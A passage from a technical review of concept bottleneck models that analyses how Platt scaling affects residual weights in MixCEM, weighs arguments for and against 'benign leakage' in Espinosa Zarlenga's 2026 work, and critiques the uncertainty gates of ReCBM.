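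In an ordinary CBM, Platt scaling only changes the scale on which the label predictor receives each concept. In MixCEM, it also changes the weight given to the residuals. The table shows this effect for a Platt map with a = 0.5 and b = 0, which halves every logit.

| Concept probability | Residual weight | Recalibrated probability | New residual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
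| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.909 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.750 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.604 | 0.03 |

Suppose a user has corrected every concept in a noisy photograph of a cat. The fixed vectors give "cat" a 2-point lead over "dog", but the noise has distorted the residuals, which at full strength would favour "dog" by 3 points. If every concept has a probability of 0.99, the residuals count for 0.92 · 3 = 2.76 points, and the model predicts "dog". If recalibration lowers the probabilities to 0.909, the residuals count for only 1.68 points, and the model predicts "cat".

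The same change can also lower the probability of the correct answer on clean photographs. If the concepts cannot distinguish the two animals and the residuals correctly favour "cat" by 3 points, recalibration lowers the probability of "cat" from 94% to 84%.

Reducing the weight w doesn't remove the leaked information unless w is exactly zero. After a correction to "present", the label predictor receives the fixed vector plus w times the residual. A retrained label predictor could subtract the fixed vector and amplify what remains. Platt scaling therefore limits how much the existing label predictor uses the leaked information, but retraining could undo much of this effect.

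The residual's weight can also leak information. In the earlier collar example, the calibrated probability was 0.5 for every cat and 0.2 or 0.8 for every dog, so MixCEM would give the residual a weight of 0 for cats and 0.28 for dogs. Even after a user entered the true value for "collar", a flexible label predictor could recognize a cat because its vector would exactly match one of the fixed vectors.

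Recalibration can also increase a residual's weight. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted the concept loss to compensate for imbalanced concepts on every task except CelebA. A ninefold weight on positive examples adds log 9 to the logit, which Platt scaling can correct with b = −log 9. The correction changes a concept probability of 0.7 to 0.21 and raises the residual weight from 0.12 to 0.27.

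In this example, the prediction also switches from "present" to "absent". A nonzero b can change concept accuracy by switching predictions in this way. With a weighted concept loss, b may well be far from zero.

### Results with and without Platt scaling

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared MixCEM with and without Platt scaling on six tasks: CUB and AwA2, each with complete and incomplete concept sets, CIFAR-10, and CelebA. They fitted the Platt maps on validation images, then corrected randomly chosen concepts on clean test images and on images with salt-and-pepper noise. They plotted label accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, but did not give a table of values.

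Platt scaling helped on noisy images, mainly on the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2. It lowered accuracy only on CelebA, where the task is to predict one of 256 combinations of eight facial attributes from six of them. Choosing the model's settings by accuracy under intervention on validation data also led to Platt scaling for every task except CelebA. With or without Platt scaling, the model reached high accuracy on noisy images after enough corrections, so the paper calls Platt scaling helpful but not essential.

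Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the CelebA concepts are so subjective that the model was never overconfident about them. Another possible reason is that the concept loss on CelebA is unweighted, so there is no shift for Platt scaling to correct. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

The comparison also does not measure leakage. Platt scaling changes both the residual weights and the proportions in which the model mixes the vectors for "present" and "absent", so an improvement could come from better concept probabilities instead of weaker residuals. The right-hand end of each curve, where a user has corrected every concept, is more informative. The mixing proportions there are all 0 or 1, so any remaining effect of Platt scaling must come from the residual weights.

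The probabilities may also be poorly calibrated on the images for which the weights matter most. The validation images come from the training distribution, so a calibration map that is correct for clear photographs may still leave the model overconfident on noisy ones.

### The argument for benign leakage

MixCEM treats leakage as useful but risky. In a paper of his own in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga went further and argued that trying to eliminate leakage makes concept-based models impractical. As explained earlier, benign leakage sits in residual parts that interventions leave alone. Let C be the true concepts, R the residual parts, Y the label and X the image. The residuals must then supply the label information that the concepts lack:

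I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The additional loss in his experiments, which penalizes label errors made after every concept has been corrected, encourages this. The best label predictor then has an average loss of

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so training can reduce the loss only by putting more label information into the residuals, R. Suppose the true concepts leave 2 bits of uncertainty about the species and the image could resolve 1.5 of them. Ideal training would put all 1.5 bits into R and leave a loss of 0.5 bits. By Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, this model would leak as much as possible. The dispute is therefore partly about where the model stores the information, which their definition leaves out.

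The derivation assumes that an intervention changes only the concept part. The loss does not guarantee this, or that the label predictor responds to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that both follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true concept is already available in a known place, encoding it again elsewhere is unnecessary.

His experiments on CUB with 22 concepts offer some support. Without the extra loss, several leaky models barely improved or got worse as users corrected concepts. They included jointly trained CBMs that pass on logits, hybrid CBMs with 500 unlabelled values, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions. With the extra loss, all of these models improved with corrections. In a more extreme test, he trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but replaced 22 of its neurons with true concept values when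 computing the extra loss. Those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's label predictions.

He found similar results on four other tasks, including AwA2 with nine concepts and a set of scene photographs with 717 classes. But a model has to store its leaked information where interventions don't overwrite it, and jointly trained soft CBMs have nowhere to do this. When trained with the extra loss, they started with higher label accuracy than independent CBMs on AwA2, then became less accurate as users corrected concepts. Calibrating their concept scores would not have prevented this.

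### The case against benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make interventions ineffective, as it did in his own models before he added the extra loss. He claims that interventions can still work despite leakage, and the experiments support this for the models and data sets he tried.

His argument about explanations is less convincing. He points out that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, and concludes that the more accurate leaky model is preferable. But explaining why a bird belongs to a species is different from explaining how the model reached its answer. With an ordinary linear CBM, a user can recompute the prediction from the displayed concept scores and weights, even if the concepts are too few to identify the species reliably. If the model also uses 500 unlabelled values, the displayed concepts no longer determine the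 prediction.

He argues that claims about lost interpretability cannot be tested unless critics say how they would measure it. This is a fair demand. One suitable test would be to swap the unlabelled values between photographs with the same true concepts and measure the share of predictions that change, which would show how often the named concepts were not enough to explain the result. He found that the largest concept weights were similar in leaky and independent models, but that does not show how often this happens.

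Unfamiliar inputs are a more practical problem. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions fail on such inputs and may help a model learn shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label only in the training data. He sets these concerns aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general, and he does not test the extra loss on shifted data in his 2026 experiments. But the noisy-bird results show that leakage adds a specific risk, since correcting every concept removed the effect of the noise in the ordinary CBM but not in the model with a residual connection.

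MixCEM's entropy factor can reduce that risk only if unfamiliar inputs make the concept predictions uncertain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested MixCEM on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background during training and a different one at test time. With the full concept set and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate on the new backgrounds than an ordinary CBM, possibly because a concept such as black wings can be clearly visible on any background. The concept probability would then stay high, and the residual, which may encode the old background, would keep its weight. Calibrating the concept probability would not help if the model were right to be confident about the wings. MixCEM did better than the other models when the concept set was incomplete, so the residuals were still useful in that case.

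His 2026 paper reports no leakage scores. The model can pass label information through hundreds of unlabelled values instead of its concept scores, so the concept scores might leak less than in an ordinary CBM. Measuring leakage in the concept scores separately from the residuals would test this.

### Using uncertainty to control exchanges between concepts

Uncertainty can also control how much one concept prediction affects another. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a CBM that uses reliable concepts to correct unreliable ones. For each concept, the model predicts a probability and a separate uncertainty u between 0 and 1. It also learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other. A confident prediction of "scales", for example, can lower the probability of "fur".

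Three factors, called gates, regulate these corrections. A source gate reduces the influence of uncertain concepts on others. A receiver gate makes uncertain concepts more open to correction. After five or ten rounds of correction, an anchor gate combines the original probability with the corrected one:

final probability = a · original + (1 − a) · corrected, with a = (1 − g) · (1 − u)

Here g measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much evidence the related concepts provided at the start. If g is 0.2 and u is 0.1, the original probability has a weight of 0.72. If u is 1, its weight in this last step is 0.

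Sui and colleagues tested the model on bird photographs, images of white blood cells and synthetic data. They flipped an increasing share of the concept predictions and set u to 1 for the flipped concepts. The model's label accuracy averaged 57.6% across all shares and data sets, compared with 36.1% for the next best model, a stochastic CBM. On the blood cells, with half of the concepts flipped, disabling the gates reduced label accuracy from 76.0% to 14.7%.

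The model also supports a weaker intervention, in which a user marks a concept as unreliable without giving its true value. In a test with half of the concepts switched, concept and label accuracy rose as the researchers marked more of the wrong ones. This could help a doctor who can see that an image is too blurred to judge a feature.

The researchers set the uncertainty of every switched or marked concept to 1, so these results show what the gates can do when the uncertainties correctly identify the errors, but not how well the model finds its own errors. A concept predictor that is wrong but has low uncertainty would still influence the others.

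The predicted uncertainties are also unlikely to be calibrated. One part of the training loss pushes u towards 1 for wrong predictions and 0 for correct ones, but gives the two groups equal total weight. If 5% of all concept predictions are wrong, minimizing this part of the loss gives u = 0.5 to a prediction with a 5% chance of error and u = 0.83 to one with a 20% chance. These values can still rank predictions by reliability, but they make the gates discount ordinary predictions heavily. Post-hoc calibration could turn them into error probabilities, but the gates would then need retraining for the new scale.

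Sui and colleagues' main experiments do not measure leakage, and the design could increase it. The label predictor receives only the final concept probabilities, but each probability depends on several other concepts and on uncertainties computed from the image. The label loss also helps train both the concept predictor and the correction step, which rewards them for passing on label information. A fair test would measure leakage between concepts before and after the correction step, because the step could improve concept accuracy and still make each score carry more information about the other concepts than the true concepts carry about each other.
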